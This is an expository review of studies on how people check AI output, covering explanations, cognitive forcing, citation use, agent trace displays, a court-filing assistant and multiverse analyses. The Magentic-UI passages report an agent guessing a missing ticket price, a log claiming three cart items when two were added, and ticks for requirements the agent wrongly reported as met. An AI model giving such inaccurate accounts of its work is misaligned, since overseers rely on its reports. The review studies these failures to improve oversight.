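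Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, which may increase the risk of misleading people. Digital Health Insights describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from images. Explanations written by a language model strongly influenced the lay participants, even when the explanations were wrong. In HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which appears to cover the same study, co-author Roxana Daneshjou says that people with the least medical knowledge were the most likely to be misled.

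Adding more detail does not guarantee better scrutiny. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested a deliberately extreme case, in which viewers saw increasing amounts of information about a biased model. As the title indicates, the additional information led to unjustified support for the model.

However, explanations don't always persuade. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that adding explanations did not make clinicians follow the AI's suggestions significantly more closely. Some participants commented that the factors in the explanation made no physiological sense. Others may have formed a habit of using or ignoring the explanations early in a long series of decisions.

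### Shapley values in risk review

A 2026 experiment tested one of the most common kinds of explanation on people who review risk cases. Shapley values divide a model's score among the features of a case, such as the amount and country of a payment. For feature i, out of d features in total, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's expected score when only the features in S are available. The formula averages how much the feature changes the score over every order in which the features could be added.

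Suppose a fraud score is 10 with no information, 30 with the amount alone, 20 with the country alone, and 60 with both. The amount adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30. The country adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. Together they account for the full rise from 10 to 60.

Computing v(S) requires choosing what to substitute for a missing feature, such as zero, the average, or values drawn from other cases. Each option can yield a different explanation of the same score, but a reviewer looking at a bar chart of Shapley values would probably not suspect that the explanation itself depends on an analytical choice.

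*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the method. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some without any explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy. Depending on the version, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss. Professional analysts typically worked faster than the other participants but were no more accurate.

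With three of the versions, however, the odds of a reviewer giving a higher confidence rating were about one and a half times as high as with no explanation. This doesn't prove that reviewers accepted more wrong scores, but a manager who judged the tool by their confidence would have concluded that it worked. The usual automated tests of explanation quality were no better a guide, since high scores on them did not correlate with greater clarity or confidence.

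### Making people think first

Explanations may fail because people don't study them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, propose that people seldom analyse each recommendation and instead form a general rule about whether to trust the AI. They borrowed a remedy from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's habitual thinking. This remedy, *cognitive forcing*, makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or at least gives them reason to reflect first.

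Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave the right advice on three-quarters of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then decide whether to revise. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to remove.

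| | No AI | AI with explanation | Explanation plus forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but participants still did much worse than people who had never seen the AI's advice. Over all questions, forcing made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72% with explanations alone and 67% with forcing. These rough figures suggest that forcing also led participants to reject some good advice, as reviewer A did, which offset part of the gain from catching errors. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so it can't show how much of the harm from wrong advice came from the explanation.

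Forcing can also make a system more demanding and less liked, though the evidence is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but did not find the task harder. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less on average, but these differences were not statistically significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore choose the design that helps users catch fewer errors.

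When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier step, identifying which ingredient to remove.

Experiments that measure weight of advice ask participants for an initial estimate before showing them the advice, just as the design in which people answer first does. Participants may therefore be more careful with AI advice in these experiments than at work, where nobody asks for their own estimate first.

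Later work has tried other ways to make people reflect. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. In one experiment, people judged the logic of a claim better when the AI phrased its explanation as a question, such as whether a headache implies flu. In another, physicians who saw evidence for and against a diagnosis were hardly more accurate, although they valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their decisions. Fischer and colleagues also propose their own questions for prompting reflection, but have not yet tested whether these improve decisions.

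### Where explanations do help

Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments, including the maze study on which Fok and Weld base their example. Following a drawn route is quicker than solving a maze, so the explanation saves the most work when the maze is hard. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI supplied a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced its output, than when it gave only its prediction. Fok and Weld classify most explanations of this kind as unverifiable, but how much an explanation helps with checking depends partly on the reader, and a radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and judge whether it shows a lesion.

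*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* mentions research that explains such results by proposing that people check an answer when the expected benefit of catching a mistake outweighs the effort. A good explanation reduces the effort, and higher stakes should increase the benefit. The participants in the meal experiment had little at stake. They earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. An auditor who has to sign a report has far more reason to check, but usually also has much more material to review. The 2026 review of generative AI found that paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is consistent with this account, although the two groups may also have differed in skill.

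Even an easily checked explanation may cover only the option the AI selected. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. If the AI draws a route to one exit, the person can see that it can be reached but can't tell whether another is closer. They predict that people would do better if they saw the shortest route to each exit. The pay report has the same problem, since a reviewer can confirm one gap from the payroll without learning of the other.

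## Can reviewers find errors by tracing a conclusion to its evidence?

An investigative display links each claim in an AI's answer to the passage, record or action behind it, so that a reviewer can check the answer without redoing the work. Some displays also list requirements, which are conditions the answer has to meet, and assumptions, which are decisions the AI made about things the request didn't specify. For the 21.4% pay gap, one requirement might be that the calculation covers all 200 employees, with a link to the payroll rows. One assumption might be that the executive wanted a figure for the whole company. A reviewer can confirm the requirement from the file but has to judge whether the assumption is reasonable. An assumption appears on the list only if whoever compiled it recognised that there was a decision to record.

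### Linking codes to passages and answers to records

When a chatbot summarises a set of interviews all at once, it usually leaves no record of which passages it used. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that keeps such a record in a Google spreadsheet. Each row holds one segment of text. The extension sends each row to a language model separately, with the same prompt, and writes the output beside the text. It also stores the prompt, the model and the time of each run.

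Lu and colleagues tried the tool on 23 published interview transcripts about the reuse of research data, treating each transcript as one segment. For each of three topics, the model had to decide whether the topic was present, count the mentions and quote them. Two runs agreed completely on which transcripts contained each topic, and their counts never differed by more than one mention per transcript. But the counts were well above those of the original researcher. On ethics review boards, the model counted 43 mentions in one run and 44 in the other, while the published codebook had 33 from a larger set of 30 interviews.

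Because the quotes sit beside each count, a researcher can read them and decide which ones the model should not have counted. Lu and colleagues leave the discrepancy unresolved. The quotes help less when the model misses a mention, since a missed mention has no quote and the researcher has to read the transcript to find it. Lu and colleagues also warn that the tool can produce a complete audit trail that nobody inspects, and that a record of how a result was produced does not show that the result is right.

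*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) describes a dashboard for the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce, which publishes legal notices of company foundations, bankruptcies and changes of management. The system turns about seven million gazette records into a database that links companies, people and events. The dashboard has separate panels for searching for a company or person, viewing its file, and chatting with an AI agent. Below each answer, users can expand a trace of the agent's database queries, their settings and the records they returned.

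In one example, a user asks for the top ten crypto companies in Zürich by capital. The expanded trace shows that the agent searched for the keyword "crypto" and ranked companies by nominal capital. A reviewer who opens the trace can question both analytical choices, because the database also holds paid-in capital and the search would presumably miss a blockchain firm whose entry never mentions "crypto". The reviewer can also question why the agent filtered out three partial matches, which a note under the answer mentions without naming. Capozzi and Helbing have not tested whether the dashboard helps experts find errors.

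### Do people open the links?

People often leave citations unopened, even when their task is to judge an answer's accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT's rates were the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with less accurate references.

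In a larger experiment, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations checked at least one. More checking was associated with lower trust in the answers. Checking may have lowered trust, or participants may have checked because they were already suspicious. Some answers had random citations, and participants who checked these trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. This suggests that people who check citations can recognise worthless ones.

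### What people missed with the full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked at a large technology company and were somewhat familiar with AI agents. They reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web and run code. Its trace contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

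In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders and five of ten recipe lists were wrong. Ten of 12 attempts failed at the third task, which was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. That task is much like the ticket example in *Agentic Path Maps*, which has the same lead author.

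The agent's most common mistake in the aquarium task was estimating the youth price, which it did in six attempts when it could not find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Ticket prices also differed from day to day. The three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment.

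Some participants noticed a problem but ignored it. One realised that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Others found the trace so long and repetitive that they struggled to go back to a point they had missed.

The trace can also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two. The participant believed the log. Comparing the agent's answer with its log would not have exposed the error, because both contained it.

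Even an accurate trace can be hard to use if reviewers have to open another file to find the evidence. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports a test in which AI auditors, rather than people, looked for errors in research agents' reports. One report on astronomical data gave the coverage of a wavelength band as 58.7%, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught the error. The relevant summary in the trace pointed to a file containing the true figure but did not include the figure itself.

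### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand:

- *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes in sequence.
- *Citation* gave a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
- *Specification* listed requirements, ticked if the agent had met them, and the assumptions that affected the answer. Each item opened screenshots.

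The full trace stayed available beside the summary. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They saw two wrong answers and one right one with each display.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

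Specification did best, but the evidence is weak. On wrong answers, it led Flowchart by six judgments out of 23. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so Specification may have had easier ones, and people spent longer on it. Eight of the participants ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, and the full trace came first on average, although it was the least liked overall.

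Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have followed a similar one. A reasonable process suggests that the plan is sound, but it is weak evidence that each step succeeded. For example, a reasonable way to compare the cost of aquarium passes and tickets is to look up both prices, multiply the ticket price by the number of visits and subtract. An agent that guesses the youth price instead of looking it up follows the same outline, and a flowchart with one box for finding ticket prices would not show the guess.

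The mere presence of evidence could have the same effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing the kinds of information they would have relied on themselves. When a claim had more than one screenshot, several participants did not open them all, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

However, hiding the process did not solve the problem. Some participants found errors by noticing that a step was missing, such as reading a review to see whether its writer had a child. With Specification, participants complained that they had lost the context and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for Flowchart and two for Citation.

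### Faster, more confident and no better at catching errors

The final interface combined the full trace with the checklist of requirements and assumptions. Selecting an item showed the related text and the highlighted part of a screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the final interface for four answers and the ordinary trace for the other four, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

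| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly lower with the ordinary trace only because participants rejected two right answers when using it. The results therefore show no improvement in error detection, although with so few judgments the study could easily have missed a real one.

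The rise in confidence is a concern because it occurred when participants had accepted a wrong answer. Someone who feels sure of an answer probably won't look again or ask a colleague, as a hesitant person might. The estimated rise is based on only 11 judgments for each interface, and its interval barely excludes zero. The interval for time includes zero, so the gain in speed is less certain than it appears from the averages.

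Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received one. A reviewer who reads the tick as independent confirmation counts the agent's claim twice. (A later section covers whether an AI's stated reasons match what it did.) Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

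The setting may have hidden some benefit of the new interface. Participants could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which would narrow any difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use, especially when little was at stake.

### Citations in court files

A court issues a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. Only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so the court's staff often have to find defects that an opposing lawyer would otherwise point out. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment.

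With the court's judges and attorneys, they then built an assistant that checks each case file, about 55 pages on average, against seven legal requirements. For each part of a requirement, the system retrieves the likely pages, and a language model extracts the relevant quotes and tables. Software looks for these extracts in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining extracts. The reviewer sees the quotes and can open the original page, usually with the passage highlighted. The software check guards against invented quotes, but the model can still choose the wrong quote from the file.

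Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups had the case files and the same checklist. Three trained law students had independently annotated each case, and their majority view counted as the correct answer.

With the assistant, students' average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%. They spent 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%, less on each requirement. Their confidence rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

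| Requirement | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 47%* | 34%* |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62%* | 30%* |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48%* | 31%* |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 60% | 7% |
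| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 57% | 30%* |
| Judgment request matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24%* |

Most of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer filings that met the requirement. On the three requirements where accuracy improved significantly, the reported rates imply that students made 105 mistakes without the assistant and 51 with it. These false rejections fell by 52, while the number of defects caught rose only from 53 to 55, out of 65.

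The last requirement in the table shows the reverse. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 mismatches between the judgment request and the complaint, compared with 11 without it. But those with the assistant also wrongly rejected about five more filings, so accuracy barely changed. Worledge and colleagues caution that there were too few defects to draw strong conclusions from the detection rates for individual requirements.

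The students' main mistake was rejecting valid requests, whereas the court missed defects. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on the grounds the audit covered, although six had defects that should have blocked the judgment. A tool that mainly prevents false rejections would do little to catch such defects. However, court staff spend about four minutes on a case, and the time the assistant saves might let them check filings that they now pass too quickly.

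Catching a defect in a filing is also different from catching a mistake by the assistant. Students with the assistant overruled most of its wrong recommendations, but they accepted some where unaided students had decided correctly. Since the assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, students could have improved just by following it. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests they did some checking of their own, but the difference was not statistically significant.

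No group saw the recommendations without citations, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the citations from that of the advice. Worledge and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with 206 law students that more directly supports pointing readers to the source. In that experiment, AI highlighting of passages in legal complaints cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

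### Why checking was easier in court files

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Worledge and colleagues compared people who had AI advice with people who had none. In the final study of Magentic-UI, everyone had the AI's answer and only the display changed, so any improvement had to come from better checking. Even so, the court task had features that should make tracing more useful.

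A checklist helps less when its user has not decided what counts as correct. The law and the court had set the same seven requirements for every case before anyone opened a file, but Magentic-UI's users had no such list. In the first study, some changed what they wanted after seeing the results, and one decided that five of six recipes were "probably good enough".

Most of the court's requirements also had answers that a student could confirm by reading a document. For example, the assistant might give 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment and quote the line of the complaint that contains it. The relevant evidence was in a fixed case file, and the student could open the quoted page with one click. A web agent may draw on any number of sites, so its user has no fixed set of documents to search for a better source.

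The time saved on each requirement fits this account. The assistant saved the most time where students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the last payment date. It saved less on the chain of ownership, which took more reasoning, and on the debtor's agreement, which students could find in a narrow part of the file. Worledge and colleagues suggest using such assistants where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one, as they can with a route through a maze.

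However, the requirements may change, because some judges at the court are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules. Changing the requirements takes more work and technical skill once they are built into software, and Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that this could entrench existing practice. Reviewers who work only from the checklist may also stop asking whether it contains the right questions.

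### Sources never consulted and options never considered

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI in legal work, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A fabricated citation is an error of commission, and a lawyer can check it against a legal database. But nothing in the draft points to an error of omission such as a missing precedent, and according to the paper, the only way to find it is to redo the research.

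That may be too pessimistic about reviewers who know the subject. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that AI judges are particularly bad at noticing omissions from clinical notes, but cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as objective errors. They caught only a quarter to a third of each, so the study doesn't support relying on unaided review. Still, experts can sometimes notice that something is missing, presumably by comparing the draft with what they expected to find.

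In the Swiss dashboard, information can be lost before a reviewer starts tracing a conclusion. Many people and companies appear only in the free text of gazette notices, so Capozzi and Helbing used a language model to extract them. To limit costs, they applied it to only six types of notice, about 541,000 of 2.2 million events, and to only the first 2,000 characters of each text. Those six types exclude a long type of bankruptcy notice that can name several creditors and liquidators. In a manual check of 120 notices, the model had found 48% of the connections between people or companies and their roles.

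Suppose a user asks who was involved in a bankruptcy and the database lacks one of the creditors. Every record in the answer may be accurate, and the trace may list every query correctly, but the creditor appears in neither. The agent can search the original text of the notices as a fallback, but it did so for only 2% of the questions in an automated test. To discover the gap, the user would have to read the notice or know how Capozzi and Helbing built the database.

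A display can record some of what an agent failed to do. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study ranked Specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other summaries conveyed unwarranted confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that traces could also include dead ends and uninvestigated sources. But an agent can log only the options it has identified. In the final study, two participants worried that a short or empty list of assumptions meant the overview had left something out, and they could not tell from the list itself whether it had.

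Another participant in that study could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. In the second study, one participant objected that an agent's citations limit users to checking the path it has already taken: "We can only validate by the path they go through". Another wanted the agent to find several options and compare them automatically, because a user might not know what other options existed.

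## Does showing alternative analyses change what reviewers conclude?

An interface can run other defensible analyses and show their results beside the agent's own. Multiverse analysis already produces such results. It is still unclear how to present dozens of them to a reader who did not choose the analytical options, and whether seeing them changes that reader's judgment.

### Reading a specification curve

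A *specification curve* is a chart with one column for each analysis and one row for each option. The results run along the top from smallest to largest, and a filled box marks each option that an analysis used. The chart for the pay report has four columns.

| | Analysis 1 | Analysis 2 | Analysis 3 | Analysis 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay gap | 0% | 0% | 21.4% | 33.3% |
| Compare within each department | ■ | ■ | | |
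| Compare across the company | | | ■ | ■ |
| Use the mean | ■ | | ■ | |
| Use the median | | ■ | | ■ |

The boxes for department form two blocks, with the zeros on the left and the large gaps on the right, while the boxes for mean and median alternate. Sorting the results therefore shows that the treatment of department matters most. The format also handles more decisions fairly well, because each new decision only adds to the number of rows, though it multiplies the number of columns. The hospital analysis would need 15 rows and 243 columns.

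In the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built for *Agentic Path Maps*, readers can click a column, row or box to see a short description of the choice and the reason for it. They can also click the name of a decision to see the trade-offs between its options. The code for the selected column appears at the bottom of the screen, so readers can trace any result, including a surprising one.

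Each column in such a chart is an analysis that someone could defend, and the number of columns depends on how finely the designer divided the options. If seven of nine columns show a positive effect, that does not mean the effect is 78% likely to be positive, though readers can easily misread the chart this way.

### How many alternatives, whose choice, and when

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues searched 2,402 papers from fields such as multiverse analysis, counterfactual explanation and decision trees. They kept 56 that present systems for displaying several options at once and derived eight design decisions from them. Three of these decisions are most relevant to what a reviewer can question.

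A designer first has to decide whether to show every alternative, a sample, only the options at the current step, or the options without their results. A full display can overwhelm the reader, but a small sample may hide why the results differ. For example, if three analyses differ in several choices at once, the reader can see that the results vary but can't tell which choice is responsible.

The list of alternatives can come from the designer, the agent or the user. Users know their own circumstances best, but they can't add an alternative they haven't thought of. An agent can produce a long list quickly, though it may include analyses that no expert would defend. Whoever writes the list also sets how specific each option is. "Adjust for job" could be one row, or ten, one for each way of classifying jobs.

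Alternatives can appear before, during or after the agent's work. Asking the user about every ambiguity beforehand soon becomes a burden, because a complex task contains too many. A system can also wait until the user requests alternatives, which keeps the first screen simple but helps only users who suspect that alternatives exist. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues favour showing them after the agent has finished. This takes extra computation and suits some tasks better than others. For example, an agent can price aquarium tickets under two assumptions about residency, but it can't sensibly buy both sets. The researchers expect the most benefit where the stakes are high, several criteria matter and the right choice depends on the user's situation.

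### Forty-eight novices and one extreme result

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied whether the number of analyses on screen affects what people believe. They recruited 48 novice analysts, mostly through their university, who all rated their knowledge of statistical methods at 3 or 4 out of 5.

Each participant considered two questions, one with each kind of display. One question was whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and the other was whether size affects the likelihood of winning fights among capuchin monkeys. The researchers chose these datasets because expert analysts' defensible analyses of each had produced results ranging from negative to positive. An AI agent carried out nine of the experts' analyses for each question, and the researchers checked its code by hand. The researchers told participants only that the results were AI-generated.

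For one question, the participant saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other, the participant saw a specification curve with either all nine analyses or three of them: the lowest, the median and the highest. Before and after seeing the results, participants marked the relationship they thought most likely and set a range of plausible alternatives around it. They could not see the results while giving their second answer.

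The main measure was weight of advice, calculated by treating an extreme result as the advice. A specification curve has an extreme at each end, so the researchers used the one that the participant moved towards. If anything, this rule worked against their hypothesis, because someone who saw only one extreme could move away from it and score below zero, whereas someone between two extremes would always move towards one of them and so could not score below zero.

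| | Several analyses compared with one | Nine compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) | −0.20 (−0.74 to 0.34) |
| Distance of final belief from the median result | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) | −0.24 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| Width of the plausible range | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) | 0.03 (−0.40 to 0.44) |
| Time spent reviewing | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) | 0.18 (−0.42 to 0.74) |
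| Mental load from the task's complexity | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 0.22 (−0.36 to 0.78) |
| Mental load from the presentation | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) | 0.08 (−0.47 to 0.68) |
| Productive mental effort | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) | −0.14 (−0.75 to 0.43) |

The table gives standardised effects with their intervals. In plainer terms, participants who saw several analyses moved about 28 percentage points less of the way to the extreme. Their final beliefs were also closer to the median of the nine results, although the interval for that effect reaches zero.

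The range of plausible alternatives hardly widened, even though participants with several analyses had just seen results on both sides of zero. Seven of them described becoming less certain, but the average shows little of this. Five said they had anchored on the median analysis, and four had looked for the single correct one. Seeing conflicting results can apparently change a person's best guess without making them much less sure of it.

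Participants took about 138 seconds longer with several analyses. On a nine-point scale, they rated the load from the task's complexity 0.67 points higher and the load from the presentation 0.41 points higher. Productive effort, the kind that goes into learning, rose by 0.18 points, but the interval includes zero, so there is only weak evidence that the alternatives made people think harder in a useful way. About two-thirds still preferred the display with several analyses. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a different design, in which an AI model looks for flaws in the user's argument about a house price. This design reduced overreliance more than ordinary AI advice did but required more mental effort.

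Only six participants named a specific alternative on their own. Another ten wanted to change the variables or models but didn't name a replacement, and one of them admitted to being too rusty to think of suitable methods.

### Are three alternatives enough?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether nine alternatives are better than three, worse or about the same. Only 24 people saw each version, and the interval for every difference between nine and three includes zero. Most of these differences run in the same direction as the main results but are smaller, and productive effort was slightly higher with three. The researchers suggest that a sample of three is a promising middle ground.

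The three analyses were also well chosen, because they showed the lowest, median and highest results. To find these, the system must first run all nine analyses and sort the results. Showing only three therefore gives the reader less to read but doesn't reduce the computation. If an agent stopped after three analyses of its own choosing, their results might all be close together, and the display could make an unusual result look typical.

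### What the single extreme result leaves open

The comparison favoured the specification curve because the single analysis was always an extreme one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose extremes to test whether people anchor on one valid result. In practice, an agent's result would sometimes fall near the middle. A reviewer who saw only the median result would presumably conclude something close to it, and adding the extremes might pull some reviewers away. The experiment therefore measures how far alternatives protect a reader from an unrepresentative result. The average benefit in ordinary use depends on how often agents produce such results.

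The task also had no correct answer, so moving less towards an extreme counts as an improvement only if the extreme deserves little weight. An extreme result may come from the best of the nine analyses. The researchers weighted all nine equally, so seven mediocre analyses could outweigh two excellent ones. They accept that a multiverse has no universally correct takeaway, but they call a heavy shift towards an extreme misleading. The people who anchored on the median would do well on this measure even though they relied on a single column.

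The researchers also departed from their preregistration, the plan they had published before collecting data. Weight of advice should normally fall between 0 and 1, as it did in their pilot, but the main study produced large outliers, and they removed every value below −0.5 or above 1.5. There is good reason to distrust such values, because the measure can become very large when a participant's first estimate is close to the result on screen. For example, if the first estimate is 2.0, the result is 2.1 and the second estimate is 2.5, the weight of advice is 5. But the cut-offs are an analytical choice that the researchers made after the data came in, and they affect the measure on which the main finding depends. The result for distance from the median, which doesn't use weight of advice, points in the same direction with less certainty.

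It is unclear how experts would respond. They may already have the main alternatives in mind, so the display would add less, or they may get more from the rows of options than novices do. The participants also had the advantage of a list written by expert analysts. An agent's own list might contain invalid analyses, which a novice could hardly recognise. The experiment measured beliefs, time and mental load, so it doesn't show whether participants understood which choice had made the results differ. A reviewer who has to defend a conclusion needs to know which choice it was, but could lower their confidence in an extreme result without finding out.

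### Alternatives for questions without data

Many professional questions have no dataset to reanalyse. An answer about what a policy should achieve, or what a clause means, depends on framings, assumptions and values. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye and colleagues extend multiverse analysis to such questions. Their system represents an answer as the end of a path:

s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ

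Here s₀ is the user's question, each later s is the question plus the commitments made so far, and sₙ is the answer. Each arrow is a step that adds a commitment. A decision is a point where more than one step would be reasonable, and the multiverse is the set of all paths through the decisions.

One way to approach the question of whether we should fear death is to start with whether death deprives a person of something valuable. The next step might specify the loss as all the experience the person would otherwise have had, which could lead to the answer that we should fear death because of that loss. Another approach starts with what it is like to live knowing that one will die, and could lead to the answer that death gives life its urgency. The user sees each decision as a question with a few options, and choosing one narrows the list of reachable answers. A user can also start from an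 answer and trace the decisions behind it, or trace two answers back to the point where they diverge.

Three AI agents build the multiverse in a loop. One generates the decisions, another runs six checks on them, and a third repairs whatever fails.

| Check | A decision fails if the checking model |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | can apply a step and plausibly reach a substantially different position |
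| Faithfulness | finds that a step does more than its option tells the user, or something else |
| Distinctness | can't match each option to its own step |
| Consistency | finds that an option contradicts an earlier choice |
| Completeness | can propose a plausible option that is missing |
| Continuity | can propose a highly plausible next question unlike the one posed |

Faithfulness matters most for a reader who wants to know what they have agreed to. If an option reads "consider what death takes away" but its step also assumes that there is no afterlife, a reader who chooses it accepts that assumption without seeing it. Repairs can also undo each other, because when the repair agent makes a vague step more precise, the step may then assume more than its option states.

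The completeness check is meant to catch omissions, which tracing handles badly. But all three agents and the checking model run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the check may also miss options that the model tends to leave out when it writes the list. Gao and Xiao's finance agents showed that a model's tendencies can be strong.

What counts as a reasonable step depends on the field, so Ye and colleagues worked with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet. They turned long conversations with each into written principles and a worked example. The resulting checks matched the expert's verdict on 91% of test cases that had not been used for calibration. But each field had only one expert, and another philosopher might reject steps that this one accepted. The philosophy expert remarked that philosophers argue less about which path to take than about which questions are worth asking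 and which inferences are legitimate, and in this system those matters are settled before the user starts.

### Fifteen students and their second drafts

Ye and colleagues tried the system with 15 students, five in each field. The philosophy students developed a position with ChatGPT, wrote a short essay, explored the multiverse, and then revised the essay. One student first held that being identical differs from being indistinguishable, then reversed that answer. Another separated several readings of the question before answering it, two changed a definition or a conclusion, and one added open questions at the end.

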